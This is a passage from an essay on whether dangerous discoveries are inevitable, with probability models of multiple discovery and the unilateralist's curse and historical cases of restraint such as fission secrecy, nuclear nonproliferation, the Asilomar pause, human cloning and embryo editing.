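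The evidence itself also has problems. The number of multiples depends on how broadly we describe an invention. Five steamboats count as one discovery if the discovery is "a boat driven by steam", but perhaps as five if it is a particular arrangement of boiler and paddles. The discoverers may not have been very independent either. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, stresses that scientists work in a community and that their exchanges foster discoveries. If two laboratories that read the same journals make the same discovery, this shows that the next step was obvious to that community, but it is much weaker evidence of what a differently organized science would have found.

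The most serious problem is selection. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples show only that people sometimes have the same idea, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. Clancy reports that the economists Hill and Stein found that only 2.9 percent of the proteins they looked at were multiple discoveries. Proteins suit such a count because it is fairly clear when two teams have worked on the same one.

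Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), says that multiple invention is common and notes that rivals developed some of the most famous modern inventions in parallel. This is compatible with a low figure for proteins, because the famous inventions may be the ones that many people were already trying to make.

### Discovery by chance

Even with an accurate count of multiples, we would not directly know how many discoveries people miss. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why in the 1960s by comparing discovery to blindfolded people picking apples. Suppose 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. No one will reach for about 368 of the apples, exactly one person will reach for each of another 368, and two or more people will reach for each of the remaining 264.

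This is the Poisson model, which describes how often an event occurs when there are many independent opportunities and each has a small chance of success. If researchers make a given discovery on average μ times in a period, the chance that they make it exactly *k* times is

μᵏe^(−μ)/*k*!

The chance that nobody makes it is therefore e^(−μ), and the chance that exactly one person does is μe^(−μ).

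| Average number of times (μ) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

At μ = 1, when each possible discovery is made once on average, more than a quarter of possible discoveries are multiples. These make up 42 percent of the discoveries that anyone makes. A historian who saw only the multiples might think that discovery was inevitable, even though researchers missed 37 percent of what they could have found in that period. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed models of this kind from the late 1970s and argued that chance can explain much of the pattern that others had attributed to the spirit of the age.

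The first row of the table roughly matches the protein figure. If 2.9 percent of actual discoveries are multiples, μ is about 0.06, and researchers miss 94 percent of the possible discoveries in the period. This is weaker evidence against inevitability than it seems, because the relevant period is short. Once one team publishes, others usually stop working on the problem, so we see a second discovery only if it came before the news of the first. We don't see what the other teams would have found two or ten years later. A low rate of multiples may also mean that researchers avoid topics on which they expect competition.

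For the long run, we have to add up the periods. If the average is μ₁ in the first period, μ₂ in the second and so on, the chance that a discovery remains unmade is

e^(−(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ + …))

If μ is 1 in every period, less than 1 percent of possible discoveries remain unmade after five periods. If interest in a subject fades and μ halves each period, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, the sum of μ over all periods never exceeds 2, and about 14 percent of the discoveries are never made, however long research continues. In this model, eventual discovery is certain only if the sum grows without limit.

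Bostrom's argument about instruments and understanding suggests that the sum does grow, because neglected discoveries become easier over time. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and was working at Google DeepMind by 2025, gave an example from AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. People had the main insights about training neural networks early, but the insights had little impact for a long time because computing was too expensive. If nobody had found them by the time computing became cheap, any doctoral student could have stumbled on them. Dafoe infers that some breakthroughs are infeasible before a certain window of time, and that somebody would very probably have made them by the end of it.

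This is plausible for AI, where many people wanted the result and the main obstacle was the price of one input. It is less convincing for capabilities that few people want. The historical record can't settle the matter, since it contains only the discoveries that someone made. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have a μ of 2, and the other half have a μ of zero because nobody looks for them. The discoveries people made would then show the same mix of single and multiple cases as they would if every possible discovery had a μ of 2.

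### Competition between societies

Multiple discovery concerns individual inventors, whereas Dafoe's theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, concerns societies. It starts from a reply to historians who say that technology gives people options but does not force them to do anything. Dafoe agrees, but says that military and economic competition pushes people to take those options.

At first a group can do what it likes with a new technology, but it needs resources, and the ability to hold on to them, to sustain and spread its way of life. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours must adopt it too or risk losing resources to that group. Over generations, the surviving societies will tend to be the ones that adopted powerful technologies, whatever their members would have preferred.

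Competition between states can push governments to adopt weapons even when wars are rare. Governments can foresee a defeat and adopt a weapon to avoid it, just as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn everything from crashes. This makes the pressure hard to see in a close study of any one decision. Officials may talk about national greatness or prosperity when competition is the reason those ideas are influential.

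Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers concentrated firearms production in one place and paid the gunmakers not to make guns, and for roughly 200 years the country stayed feudal and largely isolated. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years, a revolution brought in a government determined to modernize. Japan could stay on its own path for so long partly because the sea made it hard to invade.

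The example is good evidence that competition spreads technologies, but weaker evidence that it leads to their discovery, because other people had already invented the guns and steamships Perry used. Competition encourages discovery indirectly, by giving governments and firms a reason to pay for research that might give them an advantage. They would have that reason to pursue a technology that made a first strike safe, which would benefit whoever had it first, but not a black ball that destroys the society that uses it. Competition could still lead people to such a black ball by accident while they were looking for something useful.

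Dafoe's theory also depends on rivalry. He says that military competition has declined in the modern era and that the world has more of a shared culture than it did a century ago, though arguments about national security still sway governments. If states could reliably hold one another to agreements, competitive pressure would fall further. His determinism therefore gives reasons to think that control is difficult, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

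### Why historians and theorists disagree

According to Smith (1994) in *Does Technology Drive History?*, most historians who have closely studied where technologies come from hold that they are social products and that democratic societies can control them. Dafoe found that researchers' answers depend on the scale they study. Those who study individual inventors and meetings usually conclude that people and ideas make the difference, while those who study centuries tend to be more deterministic.

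He thinks both can be right and compares them to scientists studying waves. One group finds that wind moves the surface of the water, and another finds that thrown stones do. A third notices that the water rises and falls with the position of the Moon but can't explain why. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the third just because nobody can see the Moon pulling. Similarly, a historian may be right that a committee could have chosen differently, even though another committee would soon have chosen what the first one did.

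Kevin Kelly mentions two long-run patterns in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Some measures of technical progress keep to a steady course despite efforts to shift them, and ancient societies on different continents seem to have developed technologies in a similar order with little or no contact. These patterns need an explanation, but some of the order is unsurprising, since a society needs clear glass before it can make telescopes. A fixed order also does not mean that every society reaches every step.

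### Different paths

A technology is path dependent if early choices affect where its development ends up, even when other options would once have worked as well. Sandberg lists several ways this happens. The first technology in a field attracts investment, sets standards that later ones must meet, gains from having the most users, and shapes the regulations. Sunk costs have a similar effect. Once Americans had built spread-out cities for cars, going back to dense, walkable ones became difficult.

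If Bostrom's conjecture is right, path dependence does not last, at least for important capabilities. Sandberg points out that most studies of path dependence cover relatively short periods, whereas the conjecture covers all of history. Dafoe also suspects that people overstate the role of early choices. He thinks the costs and benefits of each technology usually mattered more, though some believe that electric cars or wind power could have succeeded much sooner with more investment.

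In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects premodern cases that count against technological determinism. Marshall Islanders in the Pacific used stick charts as memory aids for navigation, and Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant society without writing. Maas thinks such cases show that more paths were viable than we would naively assume. Determinists often reply that these were not true technological civilizations. Maas objects that this reply risks circularity, because if only societies with certain technologies count as civilizations, then all civilizations converged on those technologies by definition.

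Determinists can reply more strongly by citing the economic historian Robert Heilbroner's view that capitalism changed the process. Heilbroner argued that we can say far more about the path technical change follows under market competition than about its course in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Proposed causes include cheap coal, a dense population, the printing press and a culture of improvement. Until historians agree, we cannot tell which earlier technologies were necessary and which societies were on a dead-end path. He adds that the surviving record is biased towards durable materials. In the second century, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers hundreds of feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

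Maas is right that these cases should count, but they are only weak evidence against the completion conjecture. Stick charts gave the Marshall Islanders a way to navigate the ocean, a capability that others obtained by different means, and Bostrom's wording allows for this. People elsewhere had writing even though Cahokia did not. If a dangerous technology needs only one discoverer, variety among societies makes discovery more likely, because one society may try an approach that all the others ignored.

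Path dependence would protect us better if the whole world ignored the same line of research. That may be more likely now than in the past, since researchers everywhere read the same literature and often compete for similar grants, and no isolated societies are left to try something else. A neglected line of research could therefore remain neglected for a very long time. But there are also far more researchers than there used to be, and one curious researcher is enough to start work on it.

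### When one actor is enough

In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg published an analysis of what they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and one of them is enough to make it happen. If there are *n* independent actors and each goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

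Suppose each laboratory able to pursue a dangerous experiment has a 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 23 percent with five laboratories, 64 percent with 20, and over 99 percent with 100. Sandberg relies on this reasoning when he predicts that somebody will eventually develop cheap and easily hidden deadly technologies despite attempts to ban them. He says large groups will always contain some outliers.

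Harmful publication can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose ten people can each publish a discovery, and each wants to do good but estimates the value of publishing with some random error. If publication is moderately harmful, most will recognise this, but a few will wrongly think it beneficial. If each has a 16 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one will publish is about 82 percent. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so publication happens much more often than it would if the ten pooled their judgements.

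The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but often they don't. Suppose a field is equally likely to take a warning seriously or ignore it. If it takes the warning seriously, each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, and if it ignores the warning, each has a 9 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, but with 100 laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from over 99 percent to about 82 percent, because they tend to hold back together. If all the laboratories made the same decision, the chance would be 5 percent, however many there were.

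Rivalry has the opposite effect. A laboratory that expects others to go ahead has less reason to hold back, so *p* may rise as *n* rises. If we estimated *p* from how a laboratory would behave with no competitors, the formula would understate the danger.

The same arithmetic shows why individual restraint achieves little. If one of the 20 laboratories drops out, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls only from 64 to 62 percent. A rule that halved *p* for all 20 would reduce the chance to 40 percent. If they all needed a material from the same supplier, that supplier could stop them all by refusing to sell it.

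## Which dangerous technologies have been left unbuilt?

If a common rule or a single supplier can hold back every laboratory at once, history should contain examples. Someone who thinks discovery is inevitable should expect to find none, or only delays too short to matter. Four episodes are documented well enough to test these expectations: the physicists' attempt to keep nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940, the nuclear weapons programmes that states gave up, the pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974, and the restrictions on human cloning and on editing the genes of human embryos.

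### Keeping fission secret

Szilard worried about weapons as soon as he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1934 he patented the idea, and he later persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the suggestion. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews.

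In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that German chemists had split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant they might die.

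Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was the most likely to make the same measurements. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February, but said only that he might send a cable later to ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay printing them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, Britain, France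 and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it, so only the French had yet to agree.

Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science, and he feared that others would publish first and cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department were behind the pact. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, instead attributes the refusal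 to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the Americans had joined the pact.

The Columbia papers had stayed out of print for less than a month. On 22 April Joliot's team in France published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's study of Szilard, Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

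Szilard had more success the following year. In February 1940 he finished a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it yet. He also used the paper to press the American government, which had been slow to fund the research. In a letter that an intermediary passed to President Roosevelt, Einstein warned that the paper would be published unless somebody delayed it.

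That spring Fermi and a student measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the measurement suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, but his dean eventually asked him to do so. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay a paper that suggested a way to make plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published one step of that process without seeing its importance, and scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then asking journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement.

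Weart thought that publishing the carbon figure, instead of keeping it secret, might have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured a much higher neutron absorption, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute Weart's view in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, based on the wartime reports. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle had found boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the tested graphite by April 1941. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but concluded that German industry could not make purer carbon. Coke, the raw material, was also very scarce. The Americans succeeded because a Pennsylvania oil company happened to produce unusually pure petroleum coke.

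If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure graphite works, which they already half suspected, but not how to get any. MIRI similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and he urged his own side to build it. His campaign is therefore a test of whether scientists can limit the spread of a discovery, not of whether they could have agreed to leave the bomb unbuilt. It also shows how much can depend on one group that does not join.

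### States that gave up the bomb

The countries that could have built nuclear weapons after 1945 provide a better test of that. During his presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012).

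At most seven countries actually had nuclear weapons in 1975. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, but the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that it is widely thought to have had them since the 1960s. Pakistan and North Korea followed, bringing the present total to nine.

Most countries that stopped short of building nuclear weapons could probably have gone further. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed the technical capacity to build a bomb, but only ten did so. The number of countries known to have at least explored a weapons programme is, by coincidence, also 31, according to Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* It counts 17 that launched a programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and later dismantled it, so eight of the 17 countries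 that started a programme have no nuclear weapons today.

Countries ended their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden gave up in the 1960s, when the cost was rising and public opinion had turned against the bomb. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to end their programmes. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rivalry after civilians replaced military governments. Defeat in war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme.

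The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, came late in this history and was weak at first. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. It had no effective verification and was due to last only 25 years. France and China did not join, and neither did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa, several of which had active weapons programmes.

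Gheorghe (2019, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*) explains the spread of nuclear weapons largely by the dealings among suppliers of nuclear technology, buyers, and "thwarters" who try to block the trade. She credits the United States and the Soviet Union with blocking one way to get the bomb, and warns that the conditions that allowed this may be weakening. Sandberg likewise thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law.

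The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that pressure, because countries that had already decided against the bomb had the least reason not to sign. The treaty did more as its membership grew. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and it now gives inspectors a legal basis for visiting most of the world's civilian nuclear plants. It did not stop North Korea, which joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

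None of this prevented discovery, since the United States had shown in 1945 that the bomb works. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that states always build weapons that would give them an advantage. Kennedy's forecasts may even have helped prevent what he predicted, by alarming people who could act.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

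By 1973 a simpler method had brought gene splicing within reach of many laboratories. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including some inventors of the techniques, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but no violation is known.

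The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. The American government's 1976 guidelines followed the same approach but bound only researchers who took federal money. The government relaxed the guidelines as evidence built up that most of the work was safe. By 1978, bacteria carrying a human gene were producing insulin.

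Biologists complied with Berg's request more readily than physicists had with Szilard's, and several differences may explain this. The signatories of the 1974 letter were leaders of the field, whereas Weart thinks Joliot might have taken the secrecy plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it. Berg and his colleagues also made their request publicly. They asked for a short delay to a few experiments, and nobody expected to lose a war by waiting.

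Asilomar is a good example of scientists organizing a delay, but the scientists who paused the work wanted the technology and always expected to resume. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was expanding a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques, and the voluntary pause among open researchers had no effect on that programme.

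### Human cloning

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 suggested that scientists might soon be able to clone a person. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and many governments banned reproductive cloning. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, has collected the predictions that *Wired* magazine printed in response. G. Richard Seed, a physicist who promised to clone a human before anyone could outlaw it, wrote in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A 2001 cover story announced that someone would clone a human within 12 months, and the head of one biotechnology company said that human cloning was "too bloody easy" and so had probably already happened.

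No child is known to be a clone. A company linked to the Raelians, a religious group who believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth, claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never offered evidence.

Karpf thinks the predictions of human cloning failed because they wrongly assumed that a rogue genius needs only the courage to break the rules. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team cloning humans in secret would have to deceive its ethics board and falsify its annual reports, and every member would risk their career on an experiment that would probably fail. Private money would not have replaced public funding, because investors accept risks they can estimate but avoid basic research whose prospects nobody can judge.

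Sandberg's simpler explanation is that very few people want a clone. The history of embryonic stem cell research in the same period supports him. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, which covered most work on embryonic stem cells. Many patients and researchers wanted that work to continue, so private donors and some American states paid for it. Similar funding limits had very different effects on cloning and stem cell research, and demand seems to be much of the reason.

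Karpf goes too far in calling human cloning science fiction. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them, and in 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys. Research continued almost to the point where somebody could attempt a pregnancy. The restraint has therefore applied to producing a cloned child, and it has lasted for nearly 30 years. Low demand made it easy to maintain, while bans and professional penalties discouraged the few who were interested.

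### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy before scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to its use. The norm held until November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

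Sandberg cites He Jiankui's editing of human embryos in support of Bostrom's completion conjecture. The case fits Sandberg's expectation that some outlier will ignore a ban. He Jiankui needed only a small team and no rare material, because CRISPR was already in use around the world and fertility clinics knew how to handle embryos.

Governments and scientists mostly responded by tightening the rules. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator since 2015 from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In May 2025 three organizations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, however, several American start-ups announced plans to work on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and said it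 would first study whether the method could be made safe. At the start of 2026 the three children from He's experiment were still the only people publicly known to have been born from edited embryos.

One known breach in a decade is a fairly good record here, because the harm grows with the number of children. The same record would be a failure for a pathogen that could spread around the world after a single release. The start-ups also challenge the norm more seriously than He Jiankui did, since their investors have the money and lawyers to look for a country that permits the work.

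### Other cases of restraint

Maas, in Verfassungsblog, lists many more technologies that people delayed or dropped. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, partly because of the risks and partly because of its treaty commitments. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigatonne bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material intended to contaminate an area. Some of the delays Maas lists involved no decision. Weavers, for example, worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733.

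Maas's list is impressively long, but some items are more convincing than others. It includes Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States put the needles up in 1963, so it abandoned the project only after testing it.

The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This excludes projects dropped because they were too expensive or because nobody wanted them.

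AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three technologies that were held back. Geoengineering, here meaning spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most experiments. Many countries restricted or banned nuclear power, though this may have cost them tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

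None of these technologies is a black ball, but they show that social disapproval can hold back a technology despite a large incentive to build it. Much of the pressure came from regulators, who take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. Scientists can be especially influential while a field is still small, but a norm that depends on a few prestigious people can disappear when one of them changes sides. The taboo on geoengineering research lasted about 30 years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

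The main weakness in this evidence, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who was really tempted. Faster vaccines would have been worth trillions to the world, but perhaps not much to Pfizer. If no single actor could have captured the benefit, then none had a temptation to resist.

### Why people stopped

Sorting these cases by cause helps show which ones count against fatalism. The main causes are lack of demand, cost, rivalry within governments, moral objection and treaties, though most cases involve more than one.

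Low demand explains much of the restraint on cloning. Cost did much to end nuclear-powered aircraft and contributed to Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. Maas blames infighting among officials for delaying India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles. Moral objections held back vaccine trials and largely held back embryo editing. Maas credits treaties with ending American weather-control programmes from the Vietnam War era. A few treaties, such as the one against blinding laser weapons, were agreed before anyone had used the weapon in battle.

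The first three causes can operate without anybody trying to prevent the technology, as with the sawmills that England went without. A fatalist could therefore accept all of these cases and still say that deliberate effort is wasted. Moral objections, treaties and Washington's pressure on its allies are better evidence against fatalism, because in those cases people set out to stop a technology and apparently succeeded.

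How restraint ends also tends to depend on its cause. A cheaper method removes the obstacle of cost, and a new government can settle an old quarrel between ministries. Demand can appear quickly if a rival starts to use the technology. The geoengineering taboo suggests that moral objections can also collapse quickly, though they may seem more durable.

### What the record leaves out

Restraint is probably more common than it looks, for two reasons. Maas stresses that people forget technologies that were never built. When arms control fails, the weapons remain visible, but a cancelled project may survive only as a footnote, and governments may have kept some cancellations secret. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

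The opposite mistake is to credit people with restraint when the technology would have failed anyway. Cloud seeding in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, and Sandberg notes that nobody has developed militarily useful weather modification since. The countries that signed the ban on it may have given up very little. A 10-gigatonne bomb would have been extremely hard to deliver and had no obvious use. Sandberg also doubts two historical examples that are often cited as restraint. China's bans on sea trade varied greatly in purpose and strictness, and there is little evidence that the Ottoman Empire ever banned printing comprehensively.

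Park and colleagues went back to the documents and found that the German graphite decision was a reasonable response to a shortage of materials. For decades, the usual explanation had been a physicist's mistake, which made it seem that one published number could have changed the outcome. The case shows how easily people misread motives, and other famous cases of restraint and of failure might also look different if researchers re-examined the documents.

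Lists of unbuilt technologies also have the same selection problem as lists of simultaneous inventions. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and Maas also offers a list of candidates. Such lists cannot be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because they do not include every dangerous technology that was feasible and wanted. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, separates its three investigated cases from a longer list of merely plausible ones, which includes airships and land mines.

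State nuclear weapons programmes have the most nearly complete record. Bleek tried to list every country that explored building the bomb, and roughly a third of them built one. This gives us our most reliable estimate of how often countries hold back, but it covers only one technology, which is unusually expensive and easy to detect.

### When bans work

Sandberg compares successful and failed bans on many technologies, most of them not catastrophic. Sandberg finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

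Nuclear weapons are easier to control than strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s, because enriching uranium takes a large plant, while anyone could copy encryption code across a border. Some controls worked by targeting a bottleneck. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites, which did not end online gambling but did keep a large American market from growing.

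Bans also deter researchers more than criminals, because researchers usually work in the open and depend on grants and reputation. Prohibiting recreational drugs sharply reduced scientific research on them, while illegal producers kept inventing new drugs and better ways to make old ones. A ban on a dangerous technology might likewise stop the people who would study defences but not those who want to do harm.

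Sandberg concludes that "none of the bans have been watertight." This is a problem if one violation is enough to cause a catastrophe. But for most of the technologies on his list, an imperfect ban could still achieve much of what its supporters wanted.

### How far each technology had got

| Case | What people already had | What they held back | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Neutrons found in Paris and New York | The Columbia papers | Less than a month |
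| Fission results, from 1940 | Basic science known in several countries | American publication | About five years |
| National nuclear programmes | A working bomb from 1945 | Weapons in most countries that considered them | Decades, with exceptions |
| Recombinant DNA | A simple method of splicing genes | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months |
| Human cloning | Cloned human embryos from 2013 | Births | Nearly 30 years |
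| Heritable genome editing | A cheap editing tool | Pregnancies | Three years, then one known breach |
| Geoengineering | A proposal from 1974 | Most field experiments, and use | About 50 years |

In almost every case, people stopped development, use or publication after somebody had made the main discovery. This is partly because people rarely think of restraining a technology before they know it is possible. The restraints that lasted longest also came late, when there was a reactor, a clinic or a pregnancy to regulate.

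Geoengineering is the closest example of a halt in discovery. Opponents argue that it hasn't been shown to be safe, but their opposition has prevented many of the experiments that could test its safety. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that when countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Preventing use can therefore slow discovery, at least when researchers need practical experience to make progress.

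None of the cases here shows people permanently preventing a discovery that others were trying to make. Such prevention might have happened without our knowing, because anyone who succeeded would have had good reason to keep quiet about what they had prevented.

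## If a discovery will come anyway, is holding it back pointless?

If people can postpone a dangerous discovery but never prevent it, holding back is pointless only if it makes no difference when the discovery comes, who makes it, or how many others are close behind. Fatalists about discovery rely on this assumption when they conclude that nobody gains by holding back.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

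Most people meet the argument as an excuse for something they are about to do. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (cited here in its Polish version, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) describes a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. In 2002 the British prime minister Tony Blair said that if Britain stopped selling arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don't do it somebody else will* (Butterflies and Wheels), which takes Blair's remark from the Mirror newspaper, argues that even theories that judge actions by their consequences cannot justify this reasoning.

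That reply is too quick, because we can judge an action by comparing its consequences with what would have happened otherwise. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies this comparison to jobs. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week. The same comparison applies to harm. An oil company engineer who causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, and who gives much of her salary to charity, helps some people without making anyone worse off.

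MacAskill still rules out careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man. He also discusses George, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A chemical weapons factory offers George a job, and he knows that the next candidate would do the work with more zeal. Williams thought George's integrity still gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this, but thinks that many people who face such choices lack George's deep commitments.

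His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. The excuse is therefore strongest for someone who takes the job in order to do it badly. A weapons scientist who is proud of being the best person for the post will do more harm than his replacement would, because the work would go more slowly without him.

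The effect of turning down a job also depends on where the replacement comes from. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the person who fills a vacancy usually leaves another one behind, so we have to add up the effects along the whole chain. If a biologist turns down a job at a weapons laboratory, her refusal slows vaccine research if her replacement leaves a vaccine laboratory, but slows weapons research at both laboratories if he leaves another weapons laboratory.

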